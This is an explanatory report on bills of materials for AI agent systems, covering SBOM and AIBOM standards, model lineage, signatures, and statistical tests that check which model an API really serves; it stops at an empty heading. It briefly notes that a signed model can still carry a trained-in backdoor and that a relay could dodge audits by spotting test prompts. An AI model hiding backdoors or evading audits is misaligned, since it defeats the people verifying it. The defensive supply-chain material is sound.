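# Bills of Materials and Dependency Tracking for AI Agent Systems

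## Bills of materials and the parts of an AI agent system

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a formal record of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on one another. The name comes from manufacturing, where a bill of materials lists the parts that go into a product. It suits software because developers combine their own code with open-source libraries and commercial packages, which have parts of their own. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends the record to models, datasets and the other things an AI system runs on. Official documents also use the phrase "SBOM for AI".

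The usual argument for keeping an SBOM is that it helps an organisation respond when somebody reports a security flaw in a popular library. The organisation has to find out whether it runs that library anywhere, including inside products it bought. With a good SBOM, staff can query a database instead of searching machines and writing to suppliers.

### Components, dependencies and the graph

Much of the vocabulary comes from the US Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021). A component is a unit of software as its supplier defines it. It can be a whole product, a library, or a single file. If a shop's program uses a library to send web requests, that library is a direct dependency of the program. If that library uses an encryption library, the encryption library is a transitive dependency of the program. The shop's developers did not choose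 the encryption library and may never have heard of it, but it runs on their machines because a program includes whatever its components include.

A dependency graph shows each component as a point, with an arrow to each component it depends on. Following the arrows forward from a program leads to everything it needs, and following them backward from a faulty component leads to everything the fault might affect. Some of those programs may be unaffected, because a program can include a library without ever running the broken part of it. The Department of Commerce cited vendor data suggesting that only a relatively small share of vulnerable components have a security impact where the software runs.

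A missing dependency link in an SBOM's graph is worse than a superfluous one. An SBOM is often most valuable for showing that a flaw does not affect a system, and that conclusion is less reliable when the graph is less complete.

### Why a name and a version are not enough

Looking up a component in a list of known flaws works only if the SBOM and the list refer to it in the same way. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, ran the early work on SBOMs. Its working draft *Software Identification Challenge and Guidance* (2020) calls identification "possibly the biggest single challenge" to the whole SBOM model. One SBOM author may record a component as com.sun.java and another as com.oracle.java, depending on when each began keeping records. Two authors may also give different components the same name. Even a correct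 name can become outdated when one company buys another, or when volunteers split a project in two and continue both versions.

One remedy is to assign each component an official label and publish it. The two best-known schemes are Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) and the package URL, which builds the label from the package manager that distributes the software. The weakness is that somebody has to assign the labels. According to *Software Identification Ecosystem Option Analysis* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), CPE labels are often created only after someone finds a vulnerability, so the first report can't include one.

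The alternative is to compute the identifier from the software itself. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the file changes. Anyone who has the file can calculate the hash without asking anyone else. Unlike a label, a hash can also reveal that a file has been tampered with when its name and version number are unchanged. But a large application consists of many files, and it is not obvious which to hash. CISA gives the example of a launcher file that stays the same between releases, so its hash would give several versions the same identifier. A hash also can't express a range of versions, which is what vulnerability reports usually cover. CISA concluded that no existing identifier is both available wherever people need it and suitable for identifying both single versions and groups of versions. In practice, it is best to include several identifiers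 for each component in a record.

### From the 2021 minimum to the 2026 minimum

NTIA convened an open working process on software transparency in 2018. In May 2021, a presidential executive order on cybersecurity gave the Department of Commerce sixty days to publish minimum elements for an SBOM, and the department did so on July 12. The minimum elements included seven data fields: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationship, author of the record, and timestamp. SBOM authors had to list only the top-level dependencies, with enough detail for a reader to look for the rest. Where they did not know a component's further dependencies, they had to mark a "known unknown" so that readers would not mistake a gap in the record for a component with no dependencies.

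On July 29, 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies, from North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania, replaced that baseline. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has seventeen fields. Eight describe each component:

- its producer, name, version and identifiers
- its dependency relationships
- its hash, and the algorithm that produced the hash
- its licence

The other nine fields describe the SBOM itself, including who wrote it, with what tool, and at what stage of the software's life. The stage matters because a scan of source code and a scan of the finished program can yield different lists. The author should also sign the record digitally. Six practices accompany the fields, including creating a new SBOM for every new version of the software and using a machine-processable format, currently SPDX or CycloneDX.

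The new coverage rule matters most for agent systems. An SBOM should now include every component of the software, including transitive dependencies. In context, "There is no minimum depth" means that the old stopping point at the top level no longer applies. CISA explains that the 2021 rule reflected the limits of the tools available then. CISA also split the old "known unknown" category in two, so an author who leaves a field empty should state whether the information is unknown or deliberately withheld. A recipient may treat an SBOM with essential data withheld as incomplete. The 2021 text urged recipients to tolerate occasional honest errors, but recipients may now count errors against a supplier when they weigh risk.

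None of this creates a legal duty or checks that a list is complete. A signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer may still have left things out. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* makes the same point, citing a 2023 experiment in which researchers ran six SBOM tools on 26 open-source Java projects and found that the tools could produce different dependency lists for the same project. Ordinary Java programs like these are about the easiest case for SBOM tools.

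The 2026 minimum also applies to AI software but adds no AI-specific fields. For those, CISA refers readers to separate guidance that it issued with its G7 partners in May 2026.

### What an agent system consists of

In a compound AI agent system, one or more models plan and act through software, data sources, tools and other agents. A model may be hosted, which means users can reach it only through its provider's service, or open-weight, which means anyone can download its weights (the numbers that training produced) and run it. Orchestration software, which is ordinary code usually built on an agent framework, determines when to call the model and what to do with its output. Prompts specify the model's role and limits. Many systems also route their model calls through a gateway, a library or service that gives developers a single interface to many providers. A gateway holds the credentials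 for the providers behind it, and attackers have already compromised a popular one, LiteLLM.

An agent system also includes retrieval data, tools and sub-agents. Retrieval data is the store of documents that the system searches to give the model relevant text. Tools let the agent take actions, such as sending an email or changing a record. A sub-agent is another agent that handles part of a task, and a different company may run it. All of these parts need machines, which often belong to a cloud host.

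Some of these parts do not fit well into a record designed for software packages. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that system prompts are not part of any software package, and that a version number cannot fully describe how model weights will behave.

Agents increasingly get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as a replacement for building a custom connection to every new data source. A tool server is a program that offers tools, and sometimes data or ready-made prompts, to any application that connects to it. It can run on the same machine as the application or as a remote service. The application requests a list of the server's tools, with each tool's name, plain-language description and expected inputs, and the model chooses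 from that list. In July 2026 the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

This affects anyone keeping a record in two ways. First, the tool descriptions are part of how the system works, because the model plans by reading them. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) argues for this reason that a third-party server is more than an installed package. Second, the agent receives the list of tools while the system is running. One design principle of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification is that servers and clients evolve independently, so the operator of a remote server can change what an agent is able to do without any change to the agent's own code.

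The connections between an agent system's parts matter as much as the parts themselves. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that reads an agent's source code and recovers its dependency graph. In the paper's example, a research agent can search the web and an operations agent can send email, subject to approval. The research agent has no email tool, but one line of code lets it hand work to the operations agent, so a request to the research agent can lead the operations agent to send an email. A list of the installed packages would show the agent framework but not this route. When the team ran the program on 60 real agent projects, the median project had 17 parts and 28 connections.

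### The refund assistant

In a small invented example, an online shop uses an AI assistant to handle refund requests. A planner, which calls a hosted model from provider A, reads the customer's message and proposes what to do. A checker then reviews the proposal. The shop wanted a second opinion from a different source, so the checker runs on an open-weight model that the shop has fine-tuned (trained further on its own examples) and placed with a separate hosting company. Both model calls pass through one gateway library. The assistant looks up refund rules in a store of policy documents, writes to customers through an email tool server, and asks a fraud-check agent whether a claim looks suspicious. The shop bought that agent from a vendor, which runs it on provider A.

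An ordinary SBOM here means one that a standard tool generates for the assistant's own software. *TAIBOM* (2025) describes such tools as working from package metadata, build files, container images, compiled programs or source code. The table compares the arrows in the graph with what such a tool would probably find.

| From | To | In an ordinary SBOM? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Agent framework | Yes |
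| Planner | Gateway library | Yes, as a dependency of the whole program |
| Checker | Gateway library | Yes, as the same single entry |
| Gateway library | The packages it uses | Yes |
| Planner | Provider A's hosted model | No |
| Checker | Fine-tuned model | No |
| Fine-tuned model | Original open-weight model | No |
| Fine-tuned model | Separate hosting company | No |
| Assistant | Policy-document store | Only the library that connects to it |
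| Assistant | Email tool server | Only the library that connects to it, if the server is remote |
| Assistant | Fraud-check agent | No |
| Fraud-check agent | Provider A's hosted model | No |

Each agent has one dependency arrow to the gateway and another to its own model. The gateway has no arrows to the models, even though calls pass through it to reach them, because the gateway library works without either model. Dependencies are also transitive, so arrows from the gateway to both models would wrongly show the planner as depending on the checker's model.

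An ordinary SBOM handles the gateway better than any other part of this system. If someone finds a flaw in the gateway, the shop can look it up in the SBOM. But the SBOM lists the gateway only once, while the graph has two arrows for it, so the SBOM doesn't show that the planner and the agent meant to check the planner both rely on the same library.

Provider A's model is absent because there is no package for a scanner to find. In the shop's code, the model is probably just a name in a settings file. It is not entirely clear whether the model should be in the SBOM. In 2021 a dependency was defined as something a program includes, and no program includes a model running on another company's computers. The 2026 definition is based on whether one component "is necessary for the operation of the other", which fits the model, and CISA counts AI systems and online services among possible components.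 Yet the explanation under that definition still describes dependencies in terms of inclusion. The shop could add the entry by hand, with the provider's name, whatever version the provider advertises, and "unknown" for the hash, since the shop has no file to compute one from.

Specialised tools have so far been better at listing AI components than at recording how they connect. Wang and colleagues compared their own program with three existing AI bill-of-materials generators on 100 agent projects. One of the three produced 3,615 entries but no connections, and another found 971 components but did not link any agent to its tools or model. Their own program recovered 1,008 such links. However, the comparison uses their own scheme for what a record should contain, and the program's graph covers what an agent could do, including calls it may never make.

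Reading the source code would reveal most of the arrows that start inside the assistant, but not the last one in the table, which is the fraud-check vendor's choice of provider A. That choice appears nowhere in the shop's code, settings or network traffic, so the shop can learn of it only if the vendor discloses it. The vendor could also switch providers without the shop noticing.

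## What an AI bill of materials records

CISA left the AI-specific fields to separate guidance, which came out on May 12, 2026. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group wrote it with the European Commission, and it lists minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI". An element is one piece of information to record, such as a model's version. The elements supplement the ordinary SBOM fields, which still apply because an AI system is also software. They fall into seven clusters.

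| Cluster | Elements | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote this record, when, and with what tool? |
| System-level properties | 9 | What is the system made of, and where does its data go? |
| Models | 13 | Which models does the system use, and how did their producers train them? |
| Datasets | 10 | What data went into the models, where did it come from, and who may use it? |
| Infrastructure | 2 | What software and hardware does the system need in order to run? |
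| Security properties | 4 | What protects the system, and where are its known flaws listed? |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | How reliably does the system run, and how well does it resist attack? |

The document's own lists add up to 50, and so does an independent machine-readable transcription, *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026). *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), gives the total as 48 but doesn't include the count behind it.

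### Which entries a program could check

A program can check the format of almost any entry, for instance whether a timestamp is a valid date. Checking whether an entry is true is harder, because the program needs something to compare it with, such as the file that a hash is supposed to match.

Metadata is the easiest cluster to check. A program can verify the author's digital signature, test the record against the rules of its format, and confirm that a new version has a later timestamp. The dependency relationship is unlike the other metadata fields because it holds the graph itself. The working group defines it as one piece of software including another or largely deriving from it. Derivation covers the refund assistant's fine-tuned checker, but neither inclusion nor derivation covers the planner's hosted model. A program can also confirm that every arrow in the graph ends at a component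 in the record, but it can't detect an arrow that the author left out.

The planner's calls belong under "system data flow", one of the system-level properties. The working group's examples for it include the interfaces of external services and the protocols that agents use to communicate. Provider A and the fraud-check agent would both appear there. The working group accepts a link, a reference or a description, so what a program can do with the entry depends on how the shop writes it. If the shop lists exact network addresses, a program can flag any address in the assistant's traffic that is missing from the record, but a person has to read a written description. A related element covers what happens to the data afterwards, such as whether a provider uses customers' messages to improve its model. The shop can link to the provider's policy, but no program on the shop's side can test whether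 the provider follows it.

A program can fill in more of the models cluster for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. With the weights, it can recompute the hash, count the parameters and often read off the architecture. It can do none of this for a hosted model, and the working group tells authors to mark the hash as unknown when they have no file. For both kinds, the training techniques and known limitations will mostly be prose or links. So will lineage, the chain of earlier models from which a model derives, because the working group put it inside the general "model description" element. If a developer withdraws a model, a company looking for everything built on it would therefore have to search through prose, unless the author also entered the derivation as a dependency relationship.

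A program with access to a dataset can recompute its hash and simple statistics. It can also scan for personal information, although a clean scan doesn't prove that there is none. Readers mostly depend on the creator's account for the dataset's provenance, which covers its sources, the collection method, and any cleaning and labelling.

The dataset elements also have a gap, since none is meant to link a particular model to a particular dataset. An author can note that a dataset was used for fine-tuning, but in a system with two models this doesn't identify which model was fine-tuned. The working group defines the "dataset dependency relationship" as the software that helped to build the dataset, plus any dataset it derives from. The independent transcription defines the same field as the link between a model and its training and test data. Two companies could therefore enter different information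 in that field, each believing that it had followed the guidance.

The infrastructure cluster is the closest to an ordinary SBOM. One element covers software, such as libraries, runtime environments and "tools used by the AI system", and another links to a separate bill of materials for the hardware. Existing scanners can find many of the software packages. But the system-level cluster also covers software dependencies and frameworks, so one author might list the shop's gateway library under system-level and another under infrastructure.

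Two of the four security elements are links, one to the producer's published security contacts and one to a database of known vulnerabilities. A program can at least check that the links work. If the record claims a certification, a program could look it up wherever the certifier keeps a public register. A program has no comparable way to check the "security controls" element. The working group's examples of these controls include specific measures, such as encryption and prompt-injection defences, but also broad entries such as "physical controls", and its list of technical controls includes "technical controls" as an entry.

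The performance indicators cover operational figures, such as uptime and response time, and security metrics, such as robustness to manipulation. Monitoring software can measure the operational figures directly. A robustness score means little without a named test, and the working group doesn't name one. All of these numbers can change long before anyone issues a new record.

### Whether the list is a minimum

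Friedman, who led SBOM work at NTIA and CISA, and Leiserson accept that much of the G7 list is useful, but they object to the word "minimum". NTIA's 2021 document set a baseline of elements it considered necessary, whereas the G7 working group states that its elements "are not mandatory". They think this makes it hard to treat the G7 list as a baseline at all. They also argue that fields such as "security controls" and "model input-output properties" are open-ended, and that some need considerable standardisation before organisations can fill them in consistently.

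Other practitioners were more positive about the guidance. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, Dmitry Raidman of the security company Cybeats said it covers 80 to 90% of what is needed and sets a clear baseline, but doesn't adequately cover what happens while a system is running. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber also welcomed it but worried about how easily organisations could implement it. Both have built AIBOM generators, so they know the practical problems and also have an interest in the idea succeeding.

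Neither CISA's 2026 minimum for ordinary software nor the G7 document creates a legal duty, but a buyer can check an SBOM against the CISA minimum and treat missing data as a failing. The G7 document suggests elements to include without explaining which omissions would make a record inadequate. Readers can easily miss this difference, as the transcription's compilers did when they labelled the metadata elements as requirements.

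The objection about open-ended fields is harder to answer. A customer with fifty suppliers wants to run one query over all fifty records. If each supplier describes its security controls in its own words, the customer has to read fifty separate descriptions instead. Friedman and Leiserson also expect the uncertainty to cost money, because some firms will delay transparency work and others will collect data of little use for managing risk.

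The G7 publication states that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" to improve security along the supply chain. An organisation has to connect it to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and similar tools. The French agency ANSSI repeated this condition in its notice of the publication, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). Scanners match components by identifier, version and hash, so for this purpose those fields deserve more effort than descriptions.

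### A shorter list, with its gaps marked

Friedman and Leiserson propose a smaller set of "foundational fields". They offer it as a starting point for discussion and expect it to accompany a full SBOM covering the orchestration software and the connections to tools. The last row of the table lists fields they consider valuable but not yet ready for broad standardisation.

| | For a model | For a dataset |
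|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version, identifiers | Name, version or date, location |
| Integrity | Hash or equivalent | Hash or equivalent |
| Governance | Licence | Licence, sensitivity |
| Provenance | Supplier, origin, lineage, supporting documents | Supplier, creator, supporting documents |
| Harder to standardise | Role in the system | Origin, lineage, country of origin, processing history |

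The first four rows contain nine fields for a model and nine for a dataset. A supplier would know or could look up most of them. The set leaves out security controls and intended uses, which, according to the paper, need a shared vocabulary first.

It also separates a model's origin, the organisation that trained or published it, from its supplier, which is wherever the user got it. The G7 list has one field for this, the producer, which the working group defines as the originator. If an attacker tampered with the copies on one download site, the shop would need to know where it got the checker's original weights, and knowing which company trained them would not help.

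Many of the largest model developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the hard dataset fields often can't be filled in for the models that most people use. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have the bill's author record each gap as a known unknown, much as the 2021 minimum required for missing dependencies. A program can then count these entries and compare suppliers.

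They also hope that visible gaps, together with pressure from customers, will shift norms towards disclosure, but they offer no evidence that this will happen. A supplier could follow the rule by marking every difficult field "unknown", so suppliers need some other reason to fill the gaps it reveals.

### How CycloneDX and SPDX represent a model and its data

An AI bill of materials has to be written in a format that other programs can read. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the software security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both supported AI models before the G7 list existed, and both can link a model to its data, which the G7 elements can't do.

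CycloneDX added support for AI models and data components in version 1.5, released in June 2023. The current version, 1.7, appeared in October 2025 and became the second edition of the ECMA-424 standard that December, according to Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). Every component has a type. *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for adding AI checks to the SBOM-scoring tool sbomqs, gives a model the type "machine-learning-model" and a training dataset the type "data". The model's entry can contain a model card, a structured summary of the model's training, performance and limits, and the card can point to the dataset's entry. For a fine-tuned model, the entry's pedigree section can name the model it was fine-tuned from.

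Hosted models fit better under services, which CycloneDX lists separately. Ecma International's *Overview* describes services as external interfaces that software may call. A service entry can hold the address, whether the caller has to authenticate, and what kinds of data flow in each direction. The dependency graph can link components to services and services to other services. The format can therefore record the refund assistant's hardest dependency to trace, from the fraud-check agent to provider A, if the vendor discloses it.

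CycloneDX also has a machine-readable way to state known unknowns. An author can mark part of the inventory as complete, incomplete or unknown, and can limit "incomplete" to the author's own components or to other people's. None of these values means "withheld", so an author who wants to separate withheld information from unknown information, as CISA does, has to add a note. Version 1.7 introduced citations, which identify who supplied each piece of information. In the checker's record, citations could show that the licence came from the original developer and the hash from the shop.

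SPDX records each relationship as a separate entry. A model is an "AI package", a dataset is a "dataset package", and a third entry links them with a "from", a "to" and a type such as "trained on". Someone other than the model's producer can therefore publish the relationship without editing the model's entry.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a volunteer working group designed the AI and dataset parts of SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024. The group started with 103 candidate fields and kept 36. It made very few mandatory, choosing those most likely to exist in real projects. A model has five mandatory fields, which nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists as the supplier, download location, version, purpose and release time. SPDX's *AI* specification page also requires each model to have exactly one declared licence, which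 the producer states, and exactly one concluded licence, which the record's author believes applies.

A program can test for all of these. The minimal example on the SPDX AI Working Group's own website, for a model that classifies sentiment, would fail because it lacks a supplier, a release time and both licences. Yet a record could pass with no hash and no information about training data. Hosted models also fit the requirements poorly because they have no download location.

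Rajbahadur and colleagues compared SPDX with medical-device rules and found that it could hold everything the rules call for, though some of the information would go in free-text fields, which may limit automation. The ten practitioners they interviewed wanted fields for configuration and deployment, which the working group had postponed because the information is difficult to capture. This is a large omission for agent systems, because prompts and settings determine much of what an agent does.

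The latest stable version of SPDX is 3.0.1 (SPDX, 2024). In January, SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 for testing and warned that features may still change. Bennet (2026) reports in *What's new in SPDX 3.1* that version 3.1 adds a part for online services, which should suit hosted models better, and raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76.

The established versions of SPDX and CycloneDX have no dedicated fields for agents. The SPDX group planned to work on agent use cases for the second release candidate of version 3.1. CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. Version 2.0 separates declared behaviour (what an agent may do, which tools it may call, and where it needs human approval) from observed behaviour (what it actually does).

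### A record for the checker model

The shop's record for its fine-tuned checker might look like the table below, which combines the IST fields with a few from the G7 list. "Known" means the shop has the information and a program with the right file or database could check at least part of it. "Not machine-checkable" means the shop has an answer but readers have to trust the shop.

| Field | Entry | Mark |
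|---|---|---|
| Name and version | refund-checker, version 3 | Known |
| Hash | Hash of the shop's own copy of the weights | Known |
| Derived from | Developer B's open-weight model, release 2, with its hash | Known |
| Supplier of the original | The public repository where the shop downloaded it | Known |
| Licence of the original | Link to developer B's licence | Known |
| Fine-tuning data | 4,000 past refund decisions, with a hash | Known |
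| Sensitivity of that data | Customer messages with the names removed | Not machine-checkable |
| Original training data | Developer B does not disclose it | Unknown (withheld) |
| Intended use | Reviewing the planner's refund proposals | Not machine-checkable |
| Known limitations | More mistakes on partial refunds | Not machine-checkable |
| Security controls | Only two staff accounts can change the model | Not machine-checkable |
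| Hardware | The shop has not asked the hosting company | Unknown |

Some of the "known" entries prove less than they seem to. The hash describes the shop's copy of the weights, but customers' claims go through the copy on the hosting company's machines. To confirm that the two match, the shop needs the host to compute the hash of its copy or give the shop access to the file. Similarly, a program can check that the hash in the "derived from" entry belongs to developer B's release 2, but the hash alone doesn't prove that the checker came from that release. The shop knows it did because the shop did the fine-tuning.

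The shop could resolve one of the two unknowns by emailing its hosting company. The other may never be resolved, and it affects whether the checker is independent of the planner. If developer B trained its model on text generated by provider A's model, the planner and the checker could make some of the same mistakes, and nothing in this record would show it.

The shop can also fill in these fields fairly easily, because it has the weights and did part of the training itself. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that when a large software company tried to fill in SPDX records automatically for other people's models, it completed 40% of the fields. For the planner's hosted model, the lineage, training data, hardware and hash would probably all be unknown.

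## Tracing where models and datasets come from

Several "known" entries in the checker's record rely on a hash, which is useful only if readers can tell who computed it and from which file. For open-weight models, the usual remedy is to combine the hash with a digital signature.

### Hashes and signatures for weights files

If developer B signs its releases, the process works like this:

1. B computes a hash of every file in the release. A large model usually comes as several weights files plus a configuration file, so B lists all the file names and hashes in a short document, the manifest.
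2. B signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only B should hold.
3. B publishes the manifest, the signature and a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check B's signatures, but not to create them.
4. The shop downloads the release, recomputes every hash and compares the results with the manifest.
5. The shop uses the public key to check the signature on the manifest.

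If both checks pass, the shop has exactly the files that the holder of B's key signed, whether they came from B's own site or a stranger's copy. The shop can put the hashes in its AIBOM to tie the record to those files.

The weak point is establishing that the key belongs to B. An attacker can upload a tampered model with a manifest signed with their own key, and both checks will pass for anyone who believes the key is B's. The shop therefore has to get the public key from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, such as B's website or a service that verifies which company holds which key. Someone who steals B's private key can sign anything in B's name until B notices and withdraws the key.

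A valid signature also doesn't show how the model behaves. B could train a backdoor into the model (harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue) and then sign it. B might also not know about the backdoor, if training data from elsewhere introduced it. Every check would still pass, because the file is the one B released.

A signature on the weights also doesn't show how B produced them. B could sign an attestation of how it did so, for instance that it trained a model with a given hash on a dataset with a given hash and got these weights. Readers would then know who made the claim, but they couldn't easily test it. Repeating the training would be expensive and would rarely produce identical weights, because small numerical differences between machines add up.

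Another, more mundane problem is that a hash identifies a file rather than a model. Saving the same weights in another format changes the hash but not the model's behaviour. Suppose the shop's hosting company compresses the checker to fit on a cheaper machine. The hash of the host's copy no longer matches the shop's, and the shop can't tell this apart from tampering. To explain the mismatch, the host would have to supply the hash of the file it received, the tool and settings it used, and the hash of the result. The shop could then repeat the conversion and compare the hashes.

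### How one model descends from another

The host's compression is one of several ways to make a new model from an old one. The table follows the definitions of these methods in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) and adds what a lineage entry would need for each.

| Method | What the developer does | What the lineage entry has to name |
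|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further on new data, which changes its weights | The parent and the new data |
| Adapter training | Keeps most of the parent's weights fixed and trains a small part, often a separate add-on | The add-on and the exact parent it needs |
| Merging | Combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them | Every parent |
| Quantization | Stores the weights less precisely to save memory | The original model, the tool and its settings |
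| Distillation | Trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one | The larger model, even if the child contains none of its weights |

A merged model has several parents, each of which may have its own licence and flaws, so its lineage doesn't fit a simple family tree. Distillation is easier to miss because the new model is trained on text the parent generated, and a search for shared weights won't find the connection. The possible link between developer B's model and provider A's would be through distillation.

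### What the family trees on Hugging Face leave out

Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing models, and uploaders there can name a model's parent in a tag. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models from the site and drew family trees from the documented links. One tree starts from an IBM Granite 3.1 model and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Only 18 of them derive from it directly. If IBM found a serious flaw in that model, a search for its direct children would miss the other 128 descendants.

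About 67% of the models had a model card, and the cards tended to become shorter and rely more on templates further down these trees. Licences also drifted from restrictive towards permissive terms, and Laufer and colleagues note that this sometimes departs from the terms of the parent model. A company that reads only the licence on the model it downloads can therefore believe it has permissions that the uploader had no right to give.

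Ajibode and colleagues found that, among 317,133 language models on the site, uploaders had left more than half of the licence and reuse-method fields empty. The reuse method is how a developer made the child model from its parent, as in the table above. The team then trained classifiers to guess the missing labels from the repository's tags and the names of the settings in the model's configuration file. These settings change in fairly regular ways, since developers who adapt a model often drop general settings, such as the one for randomness, and add ones specific to the new task.

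Filling in the missing labels with guesses roughly quadrupled the number of traceable chains of reuse, from 31,795 to 131,788. The paper calls this an expansion of 75.9%, but that figure is the share of the final chains that the missing labels had hidden. The number of traceable licence chains rose from 60,965 to 131,356. In the completed data, 36.8% of the licence patterns contained an incompatibility, most often a non-commercial model with a commercially licensed descendant.

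These figures give a fairly clear picture of how incomplete the public record is. They are much weaker evidence about any single model, because the classifier always returns an answer, even for a model with no known relatives. An uploader could treat that answer as a suggestion to confirm or correct. Both studies also start from the parent links that the site displays, so if an uploader named the wrong parent, the mistake becomes part of the tree. The number of these false links is still unclear.

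### Checking which model an API serves

The shop can't hash the planner's hosted model, but provider A could supply an attestation, a signed statement that a particular version of the model answered the shop's requests. The signature would make it hard for A to deny making the statement later, but A could still sign something false.

Hardware can provide a stronger kind of attestation. Some processors can compute a hash of the software they have loaded and sign it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. If provider A included the model's weights in that hash, the shop could confirm, without seeing the weights, that A was running the same ones as last month. This only works if A uses such hardware, sets it up properly and publishes the hash.

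Without the provider's help, an auditor can only study the model's answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed a test for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. A relay can increase its profit by secretly sending requests to a cheaper model than the one its customers pay for. When asked to pick a number or a colour at random, a language model chooses some options more often than others. The test relies on these biases, which differ from model to model.

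The auditor first sends five such prompts to the official service, 1,000 times each, and stores how often each answer comes back. This is the reference fingerprint. The auditor then sends the same prompts to the relay, 50 times each. For every prompt, a chi-squared test, a standard way of comparing two sets of counts, produces a p-value $p_j$. This is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if both services really answered alike. The last step combines the five values into one:

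$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

The tangent is zero when $p_j$ is one half and very large when $p_j$ is close to zero, so one revealing prompt can outweigh four uninformative ones. Suppose $p_j$ is 0.5 for four prompts and 0.001 for the fifth. The average of the five is about 0.4, which looks like no difference, but the combined value is 0.005. The auditor rejects the relay's claim if the combined value is 0.05 or lower.

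Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of passing off one of 16 models as another. In the four cases they analysed by budget, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time with 250 requests, which cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. That score averages fifteen dishonest cases with one honest case, so false alarms hardly affect it. A test that caught every swap but wrongly rejected an honest service nearly 8% of the time would still score 99.5%. The threshold is set for a 5% false-alarm rate, so a company that tested an honest service every week should expect two or three false alarms a year.

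The test can fail in several ways:

- The relay may change the settings or add hidden instructions. For some models, even minor changes led to a rejection although the model was the right one.
- The relay may recognise the prompts and send only those to the genuine model.
- The auditor needs a service it already trusts to supply the reference fingerprint.

The need for a trusted reference matters most for the refund assistant. If the shop buys directly from provider A, A's service is the official one, so the shop can compare it only with the service's earlier behavior. The shop could record a fingerprint on the day it approves the planner and repeat the test each month. A rejection would show that something had changed, but not whether A had replaced the model, altered a default setting or put a new tool behind the service.

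### Telling a swapped model from changed settings

Changed settings are a problem for most tests of this kind. According to *CertClaim* (2026), several of them compare a service with the claimed model in a single configuration, so an honest provider's change of settings looks like a substitution. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix this for auditors who have the claimed model's weights. The shop has the weights for its checker because it kept a copy of those it gave to the hosting company.

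The method is based on the idea that different settings shift all of a provider's answers a little, while a substitute model adds a few answers that stand out. The auditor runs the claimed model locally, measures the surprisal of each returned text (how improbable it is under that model), and compares it with the normal surprisal of the model's own text. The auditor then finds the one temperature (the setting for how random the model's word choices are) that best fits the whole batch. This removes most of the shared shift. The auditor then counts the answers whose surprisal is still more than three standard deviations above normal. To set a limit for this count, the auditor generates text from the local copy under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations and makes the limit high enough that all of them pass.

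The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 real services that appeared to be honest. The team also simulated a dishonest provider that answers one request in ten with another model. With 200 requests, the test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The team adapted two earlier tests for comparison and adjusted them to tolerate the same range of honest settings. Neither detected any of these swaps in the main comparison on short answers.

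When the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform, the test's detection rate for long answers was at most 7%, even when a quarter of the answers came from the old release. By contrast, one provider openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. When Mei and colleagues left the repetition-penalty settings out of the calibration, the false-alarm rate for the model developer's own service rose to 26.9%. The verdict therefore depends a good deal on whether the auditor has thought of every setting that an honest provider might use.

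If the hosting company made a mistake, it would probably load version 2 of the checker instead of version 3, or the original open-weight model without the shop's fine-tuning. Either swap would be hard to detect because these models are closely related to the correct one. The shop would do better to ask the host for the hash and use a statistical test as a backup.

*AgentProv* (2026) describes a test designed for agents. The auditor puts the model in a few situations where it has to choose a tool, and compares its choices with those of a trusted reference. In the evaluation, the test rejected the substitute in all 630 pairs of models. Tool choice is closer to what the shop cares about, since a planner that picks different tools will handle refunds differently. But results on swapped models don't show how often the test would reject an honest provider, and a new system prompt can change a model's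 choice of tool as easily as it changes the model's wording.

An AIBOM can include a test result as dated evidence, along with the prompts, settings and reference. The result shouldn't go in the hash field, because a hash match means the file is identical, while a passed test only means the auditor found no difference.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

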